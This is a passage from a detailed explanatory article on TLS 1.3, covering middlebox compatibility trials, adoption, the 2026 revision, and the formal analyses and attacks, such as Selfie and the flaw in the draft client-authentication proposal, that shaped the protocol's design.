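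TLS 1.3 still allows a company to inspect traffic by ending the connection at a proxy, a machine that decrypts the data and opens a second connection to the real server. This is more expensive than decrypting a copy of the traffic, and the proxy needs a certificate that the client accepts.

### Equipment that blocked TLS 1.3

Other obstacles came from products that couldn't handle a new version. Some old servers closed the connection when a client offered a newer version. The designers got around this by freezing the old version field at TLS 1.2 and listing the versions the client supports in an extension, which servers are supposed to ignore if they don't understand it.

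That dealt with servers, but not with middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that sit between the browser and the server. Rich Salz, an engineer who later co-wrote IETF rules on TLS, explained that this equipment blocks a connection when it doesn't recognise the protocol, instead of assuming that the traffic is safe to forward (quoted in Böck, 2017, *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?*).

Chrome's developers had anticipated that draft TLS 1.3 might cause connections to fail. In *Intent to Ship*, their plan for a field trial, they proposed comparing the draft's error rate with a control group's. If too many connections failed, they could stop the trial and try to revise the protocol. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) reports that Firefox and Chrome began trials in February 2017 but temporarily withdrew support because of problems with products such as BlueCoat's proxies.

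By October, several companies had compared how often TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2 connections failed. In *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, Rescorla (2017) told the working group that the failure rate with TLS 1.3 was higher by about 3.4 percentage points in Chrome and about 1.5 in Firefox, while the increase at Facebook was minimal. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies tested different groups of users in different ways. But even 1.5 points is a lot for a browser maker, because people will blame the browser if websites stop working after an update.

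The working group disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. Browsers could instead have retried failed connections with TLS 1.2, as they had with earlier versions, but that would have brought back the version fallback that POODLE exploited.

The new handshake already looked somewhat like session resumption in TLS 1.2, which has no visible certificate and switches to encryption soon after the hello messages. The designers increased the resemblance by having the browser send a made-up session ID, as if it were resuming an old connection, which the server repeats. Both sides also send the old ChangeCipherSpec signal, which now has no effect. The server's reply lists "TLS 1.2" in its version field and puts the real version in an extension.

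Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, tested the disguise on about 160,000 users of Firefox's beta version. Each browser tried to reach the same Google address with TLS 1.2, with an undisguised draft of TLS 1.3 and with a disguised one. It made five attempts with each, in random order, and Rescorla counted a failure only if all five failed. *More compatibility measurement results* gives figures for a later draft, from about 37,000 users of Firefox Nightly, the browser's daily test version:

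| Share of users who could not connect | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, undisguised | TLS 1.3, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox Beta, November to December 2017 | 1.58% | about 2.9% | 1.63% |
| Firefox Nightly, December 2017 | 4.85% | 5.02% | 4.81% |

In the beta test, the disguise removed almost all the extra failures, and the remaining difference from TLS 1.2 was not statistically significant. The Nightly test had far fewer extra failures even without the disguise. Its higher overall failure rates may be due to the number of users in China and Vietnam, where connections often failed regardless of the TLS version.

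In another trial, due to end on 19 December 2017, Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for 95% of people who had updated to Chrome 63. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, named the products that still failed. Google had previously kept such names private, but other companies were about to deploy TLS 1.3 and needed to know.

The draft caused connections to the built-in web pages of some Canon printers to fail. Each TLS extension has a number, and the draft used 40 for key shares, but the printers' TLS library already used 40 for something else. Canon planned to release an update, but printer owners rarely install updates, and Benjamin suggested that the working group choose a different number. The final standard uses 51.

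Cisco's Firepower devices, which companies use to decrypt and inspect traffic, caused another problem. They removed unfamiliar cipher suites from the ClientHello but passed on unfamiliar extensions, including the offer of TLS 1.3, so the server accepted a version that the device couldn't handle. The devices also copied the server's random value, so they would have passed the downgrade marker on to the browser and made an ordinary TLS 1.2 connection look like an attack.

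The designers could not have learned from mathematical analysis of the protocol which extension number a printer used, so they also needed field trials. Failures in those trials did little harm because a blocked connection exposed no data and the browser makers could switch TLS 1.3 off again.

### Adoption since 2018

Some companies adopted TLS 1.3 before the IETF had finished it. Cloudflare offered it to customers from September 2016, but hardly anyone could use it until browsers supported it. TLS 1.3's share of Cloudflare's connections rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% in May 2018. By August 2018, when the IETF published the standard, Facebook reported that more than half of its internet traffic used TLS 1.3. Facebook could move quickly because it controlled both its apps and its servers.

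Holz and colleagues found that TLS 1.3 gained more support early on than any previous version of TLS, but that this depended heavily on a few very large companies. Website surveys also show faster uptake. TLS 1.3 reached about 68% of the sites in Helme's survey in less than four years (and 89% by June 2026), whereas TLS 1.2 was at 11.4% in an earlier survey after more than four years. The surveys covered different sites and used different methods, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

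The figures count websites, not traffic. A few companies carry a large share of all traffic, so the percentage of connections that use TLS 1.3 could be quite different.

### The revision of July 2026

RFC 9846 clarifies passages in the original TLS 1.3 standard and tightens several rules. Software that follows the old document can still connect to software that follows the new one.

Clients and servers must now refuse to use TLS 1.0 or 1.1. They must also change their encryption keys before a single key has protected too much data, which was previously only recommended. The more general wording on key exchange covers methods other than Diffie-Hellman, including the quantum-resistant ones that large providers have begun to use. Rescorla also renamed the master secret the "main secret".

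The 2018 standard required a newer way of padding RSA signatures, called RSA-PSS, because programmers had often implemented the older one incorrectly. The revision drops the text that required RSA-PSS, to match another IETF document.

The revision also forbids reusing a key share across connections. The stated purpose is to make users harder to track, since an eavesdropper who sees the same key share twice can link the two connections. The rule was added late, and according to *AUTH48*, an email thread from the final checks before publication, the editors of the standard were still confirming it after 9 April 2026.

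The rule also prevents the simplest version of the data-centre monitoring proposed in 2017, in which a server keeps using one Diffie-Hellman secret. But a server could still allow monitoring by generating a different key share for each connection from a secret it shares with the monitoring equipment, and the browser couldn't detect this.

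## How was TLS 1.3 analysed before release, and what did that find?

The field trials showed whether TLS 1.3 could get through existing networks, but not whether it was secure. To find that out, the working group began publishing drafts in April 2014 and invited researchers to break them or prove them secure. It published 28 drafts, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a review of how people specify and verify protocols.

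Van der Merwe and Paterson call this cycle "design-break-fix-release" because analysis comes before release, whereas in "design-release-break-patch" it comes after. The fix for the renegotiation flaw protected nobody until server operators installed it. The working group could fix the same kind of flaw in a draft by changing the text, and only a few test programs then needed updating.

Researchers could still publish under the new cycle. Van der Merwe, who took part in the work herself, notes that several papers on the drafts appeared at leading conferences, but that they mostly proved parts of TLS 1.3 secure rather than presenting new attacks. She thinks researchers had come to appreciate how important TLS was. Removing RC4, CBC mode and RSA key exchange also left fewer attacks to find, which may have contributed.

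### Two ways to check a protocol

Researchers used two main methods, and a protocol of three messages is enough to show both. Van der Merwe introduces her own method with a basic version of the station-to-station protocol, which Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener published in 1992. The client and the server each have a signing key and know each other's public keys. For each connection, they choose new secret numbers x and y:

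1. The client sends g^x.
2. The server computes a shared key k from g^(xy). It sends g^y and its signature on the pair (g^y, g^x), with the signature encrypted under k.
3. The client computes k, checks the signature and sends its own signature on (g^x, g^y), also encrypted under k.

The main TLS 1.3 handshake combines Diffie-Hellman key exchange with signatures. Without the signatures, a man-in-the-middle attacker could set up one key with the client and another with the server, and neither would notice. According to *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol*, the design follows SIGMA ("SIGn-and-MAc"), an earlier scheme by the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk.

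**Symbolic analysis** assumes that the cryptography is perfect. Messages are expressions instead of strings of bits, and the analyst lists every operation that anyone can perform on them. For encryption, the list contains one equation:

dec(enc(m, k), k) = m

Only someone who has k can recover the message m, and anyone else learns nothing about m, not even its length. The attacker controls the network and can combine any messages they have seen, but only with the listed operations.

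Several programs can search such a model for attacks. In one, Tamarin, the analyst writes each step of the protocol as a rule, such as "the client picks a new x and sends g^x". Another rule lets the attacker steal anyone's signing key. The analyst then states the property to prove. For secrecy, it might be that the attacker never learns a key k if the attacker had stolen neither side's signing key by the time one side accepted k as shared with an authenticated partner. This property includes forward secrecy, because it must hold even if the attacker steals the signing keys later.

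Tamarin assumes the property is false and works backwards. Suppose the client has accepted k and the attacker knows it. If g^y really came from the server, the attacker needs x or y to compute k, and neither side sends those. If the attacker made up g^y, the client must have received a valid signature on it. Only the server's signing key can produce one, and the server signs only values it has chosen itself. The attacker must therefore have stolen the signing key, which the property rules out. Every path ends in a contradiction, so the property holds. The proof takes 47 steps, and Tamarin finishes it within seconds.

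If a path doesn't end in a contradiction, it describes an attack on the model, and Tamarin can display the messages involved. The analyst then has to check whether the fault is in the protocol or in the model. The search covers any number of simultaneous connections, which is very hard to do by hand. But no program can settle every question of this kind, so Tamarin sometimes runs forever unless the analyst guides it.

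**A computational proof** works with real strings of bits and probabilities. It shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. The proof for the station-to-station protocol is simplest if the signatures are unencrypted.

Imagine a game in which the attacker controls the network and chooses a connection between two honest parties. A referee tosses a coin and gives the attacker either the real key k or a random string of the same length, and the attacker has to say which it is. Someone who knows nothing about k will be right half the time. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which they beat that. The proof changes the game in steps:

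1. Stop the game if the attacker produces a signature that its supposed signer never made. This changes the result only if the attacker can forge signatures. In every other case, the client has received the server's real g^y.
2. Replace g^(xy) with a random value. If the attacker's success rate changes, they can tell g^(xy) from a random value after seeing only g^x and g^y. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this efficiently in a well-chosen group.
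3. The attacker now receives a random key whichever way the coin falls, so they can only guess.

The attacker's original advantage is therefore limited by the two assumptions:

advantage ≤ chance of forging a signature + advantage in telling g^(xy) from a random value

A complete proof must also account for how the protocol derives k from g^(xy) and how many connections the attacker can choose from.

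A computational proof rules out attacks by any efficient method, including methods nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Symbolic analysis rules out only attacks that use a specified list of operations. However, computational proofs are usually written by hand, and a change to the protocol can mean redoing much of the work. *EDHOC is a New Security Handshake Standard* (2024), which reviews the analysis of a more recent protocol, calls the computational model much more realistic and the symbolic model better suited to automation.

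For some protocols, mathematicians have shown that a symbolic proof implies a computational one, but *LURK-T* (2025), a proposal for protecting TLS keys by keeping them apart from the server, reports that no such result exists for TLS. Researchers therefore needed both methods.

The toy protocol also shows why TLS 1.2 was hard to analyse. The original version encrypts the signatures under k, so the attacker can try to decrypt the second message with the string from the referee. If a valid signature comes out, the string is the real key. The attacker wins every time without learning anything useful. TLS 1.2 had the same problem, because it encrypted the Finished messages with the keys it used for data. In 2012, researchers had to invent a new definition of security to prove anything about the complete handshake. TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and the data, so the standard game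 works.

### The first drafts and OPTLS

The first few drafts contained most of the removals and the one-round-trip handshake. By draft 5, the working group had also dropped renegotiation and tied the keys to the whole handshake. Google had added to the pressure for speed in 2013 with its own protocol, QUIC, which let a returning client send data immediately.

Two groups published analyses of draft 5. Dowling and colleagues proved that the keys from the handshake were safe to use in the record protocol. Their model was designed for protocols that produce several keys in stages. They also told the working group which parts of the design seemed sound. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved security guarantees in a different way, and found that the clean separation between the handshake and the record protocol made their work easier. Neither analysis covered 0-RTT, because TLS 1.3 didn't have it yet.

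Draft 7 changed the protocol much more. It took many elements from OPTLS, a protocol that Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed as a simple, modular basis for TLS 1.3. OPTLS offered a one-round-trip handshake with forward secrecy, a 0-RTT mode and a mode for pre-shared keys, which replaced the old form of session resumption. Their detailed security analysis of OPTLS considered each mode separately and left out resumption and client certificates, so it wasn't an analysis of TLS 1.3 itself.

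Adapting OPTLS created a flaw. Krawczyk and Wee had assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie-Hellman value, g^s, so the server could prove its identity by using s to compute a key, without signing anything. Hardly any real certificates contained such values, so the adapted version had the server sign g^s with its ordinary signing key and reuse the signed value for many connections.

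Suppose an attacker could use the bank's signing key just once, perhaps through a server vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack. They could choose a secret number a and get the bank's signature on g^a. With a and that signature, they could impersonate the bank to any customer for a long time without using the key again.

The working group changed the signature to also cover information the client had supplied for that connection, so a stolen signature was useless in any other connection. This made the handshake slower, because the server now had to produce a new signature each time, which OPTLS had been designed to avoid.

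In drafts 8 and 9, the group removed MD5 signatures and discouraged SHA-1, partly because of SLOTH and partly because people on its mailing list had pressed for both changes.

### An attack on client authentication

By draft 10, a connection could start with ordinary Diffie-Hellman, a pre-shared key, both together, or 0-RTT, and it could later resume any number of times. The triple handshake attack had shown that modes that look safe separately can be unsafe when combined. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe therefore modelled all these modes together in Tamarin, with an attacker who could also steal long-term keys.

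Resumption was difficult to model because tracing a pre-shared key to its origin led Tamarin back to the previous connection, which might itself have been a resumption, and so on without end. The researchers first proved by induction that every such chain starts with an initial handshake, and Tamarin could then use that result in other proofs. The analysis took about six person-months and found that draft 10 achieved its main goals of secrecy and authentication in every combination of modes.

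They then added a feature that the working group was considering for draft 11. It would let the server request a client certificate at any time after the handshake, replacing renegotiation for this purpose. The client would answer with its certificate and a signature on a hash of the handshake.

Tamarin could not prove that this authenticated the client. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues examined the part of the proof that had failed and found an attack, which they presented to the working group and other researchers (*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, 2016). As in the triple handshake attack, an employee is willing to use her certificate on the attacker's website, and the attacker wants to impersonate her on her company's server.

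1. **Two ordinary connections.** The employee connects to the attacker's website, and the attacker connects to the company's server. Neither connection uses a client certificate yet. The company's server gives the attacker a session ticket with an identifier and a pre-shared key, PSK2. The attacker gives the employee a ticket with the same identifier but a different key, PSK1.
2. **Two matching resumptions.** The employee returns to the attacker's website. Her browser sends a new random value and the ticket's identifier, and the attacker sends the same two values to the company's server. The server replies with its own random value and a Finished message based on PSK2. The attacker passes on the random value but replaces the Finished message with one based on PSK1. The attacker also replaces the browser's Finished message with one based on PSK2, so both handshakes succeed.
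3. **One signature for both.** The attacker asks the company's server for a confidential document. The server requests a client certificate. The attacker decrypts the request, encrypts it again with the keys shared with the employee, and sends it on. Her browser signs the hash of its handshake. The attacker forwards her certificate and signature to the server, which accepts them.

The server now treats the connection as the employee's, but only the attacker has the keys. The attacker can read the confidential document and send further requests in her name. In this respect the attack was worse than the triple handshake attack, which didn't let the attacker read anything sent after the last handshake.

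The signature worked in both connections because it covered only the parts that the attacker could make identical:

| Part of the resumed handshake | Employee and attacker | Attacker and company's server | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's random value | same | same | Yes |
| Server's random value | same | same | Yes |
| Ticket identifier | same | same | Yes |
| Pre-shared key | PSK1 | PSK2 | No |
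| Finished messages | based on PSK1 | based on PSK2 | No |

In a full handshake, the server's certificate would have revealed the difference. A resumed handshake doesn't include a certificate, because the pre-shared key is supposed to identify the server. The Finished messages depended on that key, but the proposal left them out of the hash.

In draft 11, the client's signature also covered the server's Finished message. To reuse a signature, the attacker would have to make Finished messages from two different pre-shared keys match, which van der Merwe calls "complicated, if not impossible". The researchers had also considered adding the server's certificate to the hash, but this would have complicated pre-shared keys that the two sides set up by other means.

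The repair came partly from the working group, which was already discussing several versions of the feature, including one with the Finished message. But members told the researchers that they hadn't known about the attack, or that the signature had to have this stronger link to the connection. Without the analysis, they could have chosen a weaker version. A separate computational analysis of draft 10, by Li and colleagues, did not reveal the problem, presumably because the feature wasn't yet part of the draft.

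The researchers reported the attack to the TLS mailing list in October 2015, more than a year before Firefox and Chrome began their trials, so nobody had to update a server or warn the public.

### The TRON workshop and the later drafts

In February 2016, shortly before draft 12, the Internet Society held a workshop in San Diego called "TLS Ready or Not?" (TRON). Members of the working group, researchers and people from industry met to decide whether the protocol was ready. Dowling and colleagues presented an updated proof that the main handshake of draft 10 was secure. Like Cremers and colleagues, another group warned about combining certificates with pre-shared keys. Researchers who were building a verified implementation suggested simplifying the protocol to make it easier to program. These discussions influenced the next drafts, and a smaller meeting followed in May.

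The frequent changes also caused problems for researchers. At the workshop, Cremers and colleagues said they had updated their model to draft 11 but were only halfway through the proofs. Van der Merwe writes that large changes effectively created a new protocol, which often made an analysis outdated within months. Between drafts 10 and 21, for example, the working group replaced the 0-RTT mechanism and the way TLS derives its keys.

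Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi analysed draft 18 with both methods, using ProVerif for the symbolic analysis and CryptoVerif to help construct computational proofs. *It Takes a Village* describes the result as the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for TLS 1.3. The researchers also included TLS 1.2 and weak algorithms in their symbolic model to test whether an attacker could downgrade a connection. They confirmed the main security properties but described how an attacker could replay 0-RTT data from a client that had authenticated itself. The working group had never claimed that TLS 1.3 would prevent such replays, and it responded by adding warnings.

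Another group implemented the record protocol from draft 19, verified the code as well as the design, and showed that the implementation could communicate with Chrome and Firefox.

The last major analysis before release covered draft 21. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) presented a more detailed Tamarin model that followed the standard almost line by line. It used up to 21 rules to represent an initial handshake, up from five in the earlier model. The attacker could also steal pre-shared keys and the secret numbers used in Diffie-Hellman. Running all the proofs took about a week on a computer with 48 processor cores and 512 GB of memory.

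The draft listed eight security properties for the handshake. The researchers proved six of them, though the proof of authentication had an exception. The six included forward secrecy and a guarantee that someone who steals a client's key can't use it to impersonate the server to that client. The researchers' model did not properly cover the other two, protection against downgrades and hiding the identities of the client and the server.

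The exception concerned client certificates. A server can ask for a certificate, reject it without telling the client and continue the connection, so the client can't tell whether the server treats it as authenticated. Van der Merwe gives the example of a server that stores messages from authenticated clients in a secure database and all other messages in an insecure log. A client whose certificate was silently rejected might start sending confidential data, which would end up in the log. The working group decided not to change this, so applications that need confirmation have to provide their own.

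| Draft | Analysis | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two computational analyses | None reported | |
| 7 | Adaptation of OPTLS | One use of a signing key allowed lasting impersonation | The signature covers data from the client |
| 10, with a proposed addition | Tamarin | An attacker could impersonate a client | The signature covers the Finished message |
| 18 | ProVerif and CryptoVerif | An attacker could replay 0-RTT data from an authenticated client | Warnings in the standard |
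| 21 | Tamarin | A client can't tell whether the server accepted its certificate | Left to applications |

### What made early analysis possible

The designers of TLS 1.2 lacked analysis tools that matured in the years after 2008. Researchers learned to prove results about complete handshakes, repeated handshakes and version negotiation. In 2013, Bhargavan and colleagues released miTLS, a TLS implementation with proofs about its source code. The analysis tool Tamarin could handle Diffie-Hellman well and follow loops such as repeated resumption, which was difficult with ProVerif.

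With these tools, researchers could check far more combinations of messages than they could by hand, and repeat the checks when a draft changed. Cremers and colleagues needed six person-months for draft 10 but about three for draft 21, even though the second model was much more detailed. They could reuse parts of the first model, and Tamarin could repeat many of the smaller proofs automatically.

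The working group also made the protocol easier to analyse. Using separate keys for the handshake and the data allowed standard proofs, and removing renegotiation and the old algorithms left fewer cases to consider. TLS 1.3 was still complex, because 0-RTT and the new form of resumption added modes. Without the removals, researchers would have had to check these new modes in combination with all the old ones.

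Attacks on earlier versions contributed most to the decisions about what to remove. The working group made most of these decisions in the first five drafts, before researchers had published much analysis of TLS 1.3. It already knew, without a Tamarin analysis, that RC4 and RSA key exchange were dangerous. Researchers also learned from the attacks what to look for. After the triple handshake attack, Cremers and colleagues built their model to examine how different handshakes interact.

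The attacks and the analysis tools helped to produce each other, so they are hard to separate completely. BEAST and CRIME drew researchers to TLS, some of whom built better tools. The miTLS project then led to the discovery of the triple handshake attack and FREAK.

But experience with old attacks could not have been enough, because three of the four problems in the table came from features that TLS 1.2 didn't have. Researchers had to find those problems by examining the new design. The working group learned from past attacks which old parts to discard, and the tools and proofs were most useful for checking the replacements.

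Designers of other protocols have since used the same approach. EDHOC, a newer handshake protocol, had no widely used earlier versions for attackers to test. Researchers analysed its drafts with symbolic and computational models while the IETF was still developing it. A symbolic analysis of draft 12 found that the protocol reused an internal key, which weakened the session key. *EDHOC is a New Security Handshake Standard* reports that the designers corrected this in draft 14 and that other researchers then verified the new version with a computational proof.

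## What did the proofs leave out, and how has TLS 1.3 held up?

Security proofs for TLS existed before researchers analysed the drafts of TLS 1.3. In the late 1990s, Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wrote a machine-checked proof about a simplified version of TLS 1.0. His paper, now online as *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (Paulson, 2019), reports that he proved all the expected security goals and found no attacks. Researchers later broke TLS 1.0 many times, but their attacks did not contradict his proof.

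### What Paulson proved

Paulson described TLS as a set of rules for adding events to a list. One rule lets a client send its Finished message if it has exchanged hello messages with a server and chosen a premaster secret. Other rules cover a spy who controls the network and some of the participants. The spy can build new messages from anything it has seen and, under one rule, can learn any session key that someone has used.

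Every possible history of the protocol is a list built by applying these fifteen rules. To prove that a secret stays secret, Paulson showed that it is secret in the empty list and that applying any rule keeps it secret. The result therefore covers any number of participants and connections. An earlier team had used a computer to search a simplified SSL 3.0 for attacks, but only with two clients and one server. Paulson's project took six weeks, and the proofs ran in 150 seconds on a 300 MHz Pentium.

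He proved that the premaster secret and the master secret stay secret if both the client and the server are honest. Each side can tell that a Finished message came from the other, so they can detect tampering with the list of algorithms. A client that signs with its certificate is authenticated. Resumed sessions are safe even if the spy has stolen session keys from earlier ones.

Like the later symbolic analyses, the proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect, which includes assuming that two different inputs never have the same hash. Paulson wrote that making these assumptions true was the cryptographer's job. He also left out error messages, on the grounds that participants can simply abandon a bad session. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections used something that his model did not contain:

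| Attack | What the model lacked |
|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher's attack, padding oracles, Lucky 13 | Error messages, padding and timing |
| BEAST and the RC4 attacks | Encryption that an attacker could break |
| CRIME | Messages with a length |
| FREAK and Logjam | Temporary server keys, and keys short enough to break |
| SLOTH | Hash collisions |
| Renegotiation | Application data before and after a handshake |

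The triple handshake attack is a subtler case. The attacker got identical Finished values on two connections because nothing in a resumed TLS handshake identified the server. In Paulson's model, every Finished message covers the names of the client and the server, even when they resume a session, so the values would have differed. He had accidentally made this part of the protocol safer by simplifying it.

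Simplifying could also make the model less secure than the real protocol. Paulson hashed selected items instead of whole messages, and he noted that this let an attacker make an authenticated client look unauthenticated.

Paulson found one mistake in his model because a proof failed. The model let the spy replay an encrypted secret and then send a valid Finished message without knowing the secret. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove does not cause a proof to fail, so it is harder to notice. Paulson knew of no remedy except "constant vigilance", including suspicion of results that seem too good.

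One of his recommendations now looks like a mistake. TLS hashes all the preceding handshake messages in several places, which he considered redundant and ambiguous. He suggested that designers hash only the items that need confirming, and use proofs to help choose them. But a proof covers only the features in its model, so an item it shows to be unnecessary may still be needed for other features. The flaw that Cremers and colleagues found in the proposed client authentication for TLS 1.3 came from a hash that covered too little. The designers of TLS 1.3 made the server sign the whole handshake.

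Anyone relying on a proof has to check how closely the model matches the real protocol, which properties the researchers proved, and what they assumed. *It Takes a Village* notes that engineers rarely write down every property they expect a protocol to have, or everything they assume about its environment. This makes complete verification effectively impossible, because nobody has a full list of what to verify.

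### The Selfie attack

One of Paulson's rules, which let a server save a session for later resumption, applied only if the client and the server were different participants. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* showed that this seemingly obvious condition could fail in TLS 1.3, because an attacker could make a client connect to itself and treat the other end as a different participant. This was the first attack on TLS 1.3 itself after its official release.

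The attack targets machines that identify each other with a pre-shared key set up outside TLS, instead of with certificates. Suppose two of the bank's machines, North and South, store backups for each other. They share one key, and either can start a connection, so each runs both a client and a server program.

1. North's client program tries to connect to South. Its ClientHello names the shared key and includes a check value that only someone with the key can compute.
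2. The attacker intercepts this message and sends it back to North, where the server program is listening.
3. North's server program recognises the key, accepts the check value and replies with its own hello and Finished messages. The attacker returns these to North's client program as if they came from South.
4. The client program finds that the Finished message is correct, because the sender knows the key. It sends its own Finished message, which the attacker also returns to North.

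Both programs have now completed the handshake. If North sends a backup, its own server program may store it. North then has two copies of its records and South has none, but nobody notices until North's disk fails.

The attacker doesn't learn the key and can't read the data. Adding a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange doesn't prevent the attack, because the two programs generate their own key shares and the attacker only has to pass them on. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, with and without Diffie-Hellman, by configuring a virtual network switch to return each packet to its sender.

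*Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general version of the attack, which works when several machines share a key. If A tries to connect to B, an attacker can redirect the messages to C, and A will believe that C is B. If C accepts weaker algorithms than B, the attacker may also be able to downgrade the connection. Any machine in the group can impersonate any other, because the key proves only that its holder is a member.

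### Why the analyses missed it

Security researchers already knew about reflection attacks like this one from other protocols. Nadim Kobeissi was one of the three researchers who analysed draft 18. His post *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), on his website nadim.computer, explained why their models had missed the attack.

Their symbolic model counted authentication as correct if the other party was either of the key's two owners, so a client that authenticated to itself passed. Their computational model assumed that only one client and one server shared each key, which ruled out the attack, but the TLS 1.3 standard did not enforce this. Much like Paulson's, the proofs were valid for a protocol slightly safer than the real one.

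Kobeissi argues that Selfie is weak evidence about the value of the analyses. Researchers had concentrated on much more damaging attacks, such as Logjam and the triple handshake, and had stated which cases they covered. None had claimed to rule out a client connecting to itself. He also suggests that formal verification may be why attacks on TLS 1.3 have been limited to such unusual cases. Verification probably contributed, but the designers had also removed most of the features that earlier attackers used. Kobeissi accepts that his own group's models should have been more comprehensive and that the working group should have caught the problem.

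People also disagreed about how much harm Selfie could do. Kobeissi thinks the application would almost certainly fail, because a client that receives its own requests instead of a server's answers will treat them as corrupt data. This is plausible for a web browser, which doesn't act as a server. But Drucker and Gueron had in mind networks where every machine is both a client and a server, such as peer-to-peer systems. In these networks, a request that comes back to its sender may be valid.

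On the working group's mailing list, Sethi (2019) called the conditions necessary for the Selfie attack "rather rare" and said it also required a malicious participant who held the key. The guidance he later wrote with Housley and colleagues corrects the second claim, since an outsider without the key can carry out the attack. Even so, Selfie doesn't affect ordinary website visits, where the server proves its identity with a certificate.

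### A repair outside the protocol

The working group left the handshake unchanged. Housley and colleagues spelled out an implicit assumption, that exactly one client and one server know each key and that the two never switch roles. In July 2022, more than three years after the attack, they told operators to follow this rule or take other precautions. One partial defence is for the client to name the server it wants, so that a machine with a different name can close the connection.

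Benjamin and Wood (2022), in *Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3*, provided a more systematic repair. The machines use the original key only to derive new ones:

new key = KDF(original key, hash(key name, context, TLS version, target KDF))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others, and the target KDF is the one that TLS will use with the new key. The context can include the names and roles of both machines. When North connects to South, the context would list North as the client and South as the server. If an attacker sends the message back to North, North's server program finds no matching key, because it accepts only keys whose context lists North as the server.

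Benjamin and Wood describe Selfie as a misuse of pre-shared keys, while Drucker and Gueron call it a vulnerability in TLS. Both descriptions are reasonable, but it is hard to blame operators for breaking a rule nobody had written down. Like many earlier patches, the repair protects only those who adopt it. They have to change how they set up keys, including on small devices that may have little more than a numeric keypad.

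### The record since 2018

The Selfie attack did much less damage to TLS 1.3 than several attacks had done to TLS 1.2 by the same age. In its first eight years, TLS 1.2 needed one extension to repair renegotiation and another to stop the triple handshake attack, and the IETF banned RC4. Rescorla's revision of TLS 1.3 after eight years was minor by comparison.

This is encouraging, but eight years is a short time for a security protocol, and some weaknesses in older versions took much longer to lead to practical attacks. TLS 1.3 also has two known risks, from servers that still allow RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 and from replayed 0-RTT data.

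Software can also be flawed even when the protocol it implements is sound. *It Takes a Village* notes that the proofs for miTLS, the verified implementation from 2013, did not formally account for timing attacks such as Lucky 13. The miTLS developers acknowledged that ruling these out would take different tools. Formal verification had also missed the errors that Ronen and colleagues found in Amazon's s2n. For software described as "verified", as for a protocol, it matters which properties the proof covers.

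New features can create flaws that the original analyses could not have found. One recent example is remote attestation, in which a machine proves what software or hardware it is running. Some developers wanted to build this into the TLS handshake. Formal analysis found vulnerabilities in one proposal, and the IETF set up a separate working group to deal with the problem.

The danger also affected a product, Cocos, which used attestation within the handshake. *Re: FATT Chance* (Sardar, 2026), an email to the TLS working group, lists a vendor's acknowledgement, a security advisory for Cocos and an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden who analyses proposals for the group, recommends finishing the ordinary handshake first and then sending the attestation over the encrypted connection.

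### Deciding which changes need analysis

The working group now has a panel of specialists, the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), to help decide when a change to TLS 1.3 needs new proofs. The group's chairs consider this when a draft is adopted. According to *tls fatt*, the description in the project's repository, they would probably consult the team about a change to how TLS derives its keys or authenticates the two sides, but would not need to for a change to the format of SSLKEYLOG, a log of encryption keys.

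If they do consult the team, it appoints one member as a contact for the draft. The chairs originally planned to ask the team whether a change affected the assumptions behind earlier analyses and, if so, what kind of new analysis it needed and how long that would take. The team does not have to do the analysis itself, and the chairs would help find researchers who could.

IETF's *TLS FATT* explains that the team's member list is public but its discussions are private, so outsiders can't see how it reaches its advice. The team's conclusions inform the working group's decision, which lets specialists raise concerns without giving them a veto.

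Sometimes a quick review is enough. The first draft on the chairs' list was about combining certificates with pre-shared keys. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), Sardar's proposal to change the system, reports that this draft passed with a small change and no formal analysis, because its author supplied everything the reviewers asked for. Remote attestation was the opposite extreme.

Sardar also complains that the group doesn't always follow its own process. The May 2026 version of his proposal lists difficulty reaching the team and getting timely answers, and the risk that other working groups will change TLS without consulting it. He acknowledges that the people who write drafts probably have complaints too. Some friction is likely even if everyone follows the rules, because designers want to finish a standard and reviewers want time to look for mistakes.

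### The dispute over ML-KEM

The biggest recent argument about this process concerned ML-KEM, a key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both ordinary and elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. An attacker could record traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so the IETF can't wait until then to replace the key exchange.

With ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key in its ClientHello. The server uses that key to create a shared secret and send it back in a form only the browser can decrypt. The working group was considering a draft that would let TLS 1.3 use ML-KEM alone. The alternative is a hybrid, in which the browser and server also run a classical key exchange and derive their session keys from both secrets. The most common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, combines ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve key exchange X25519.

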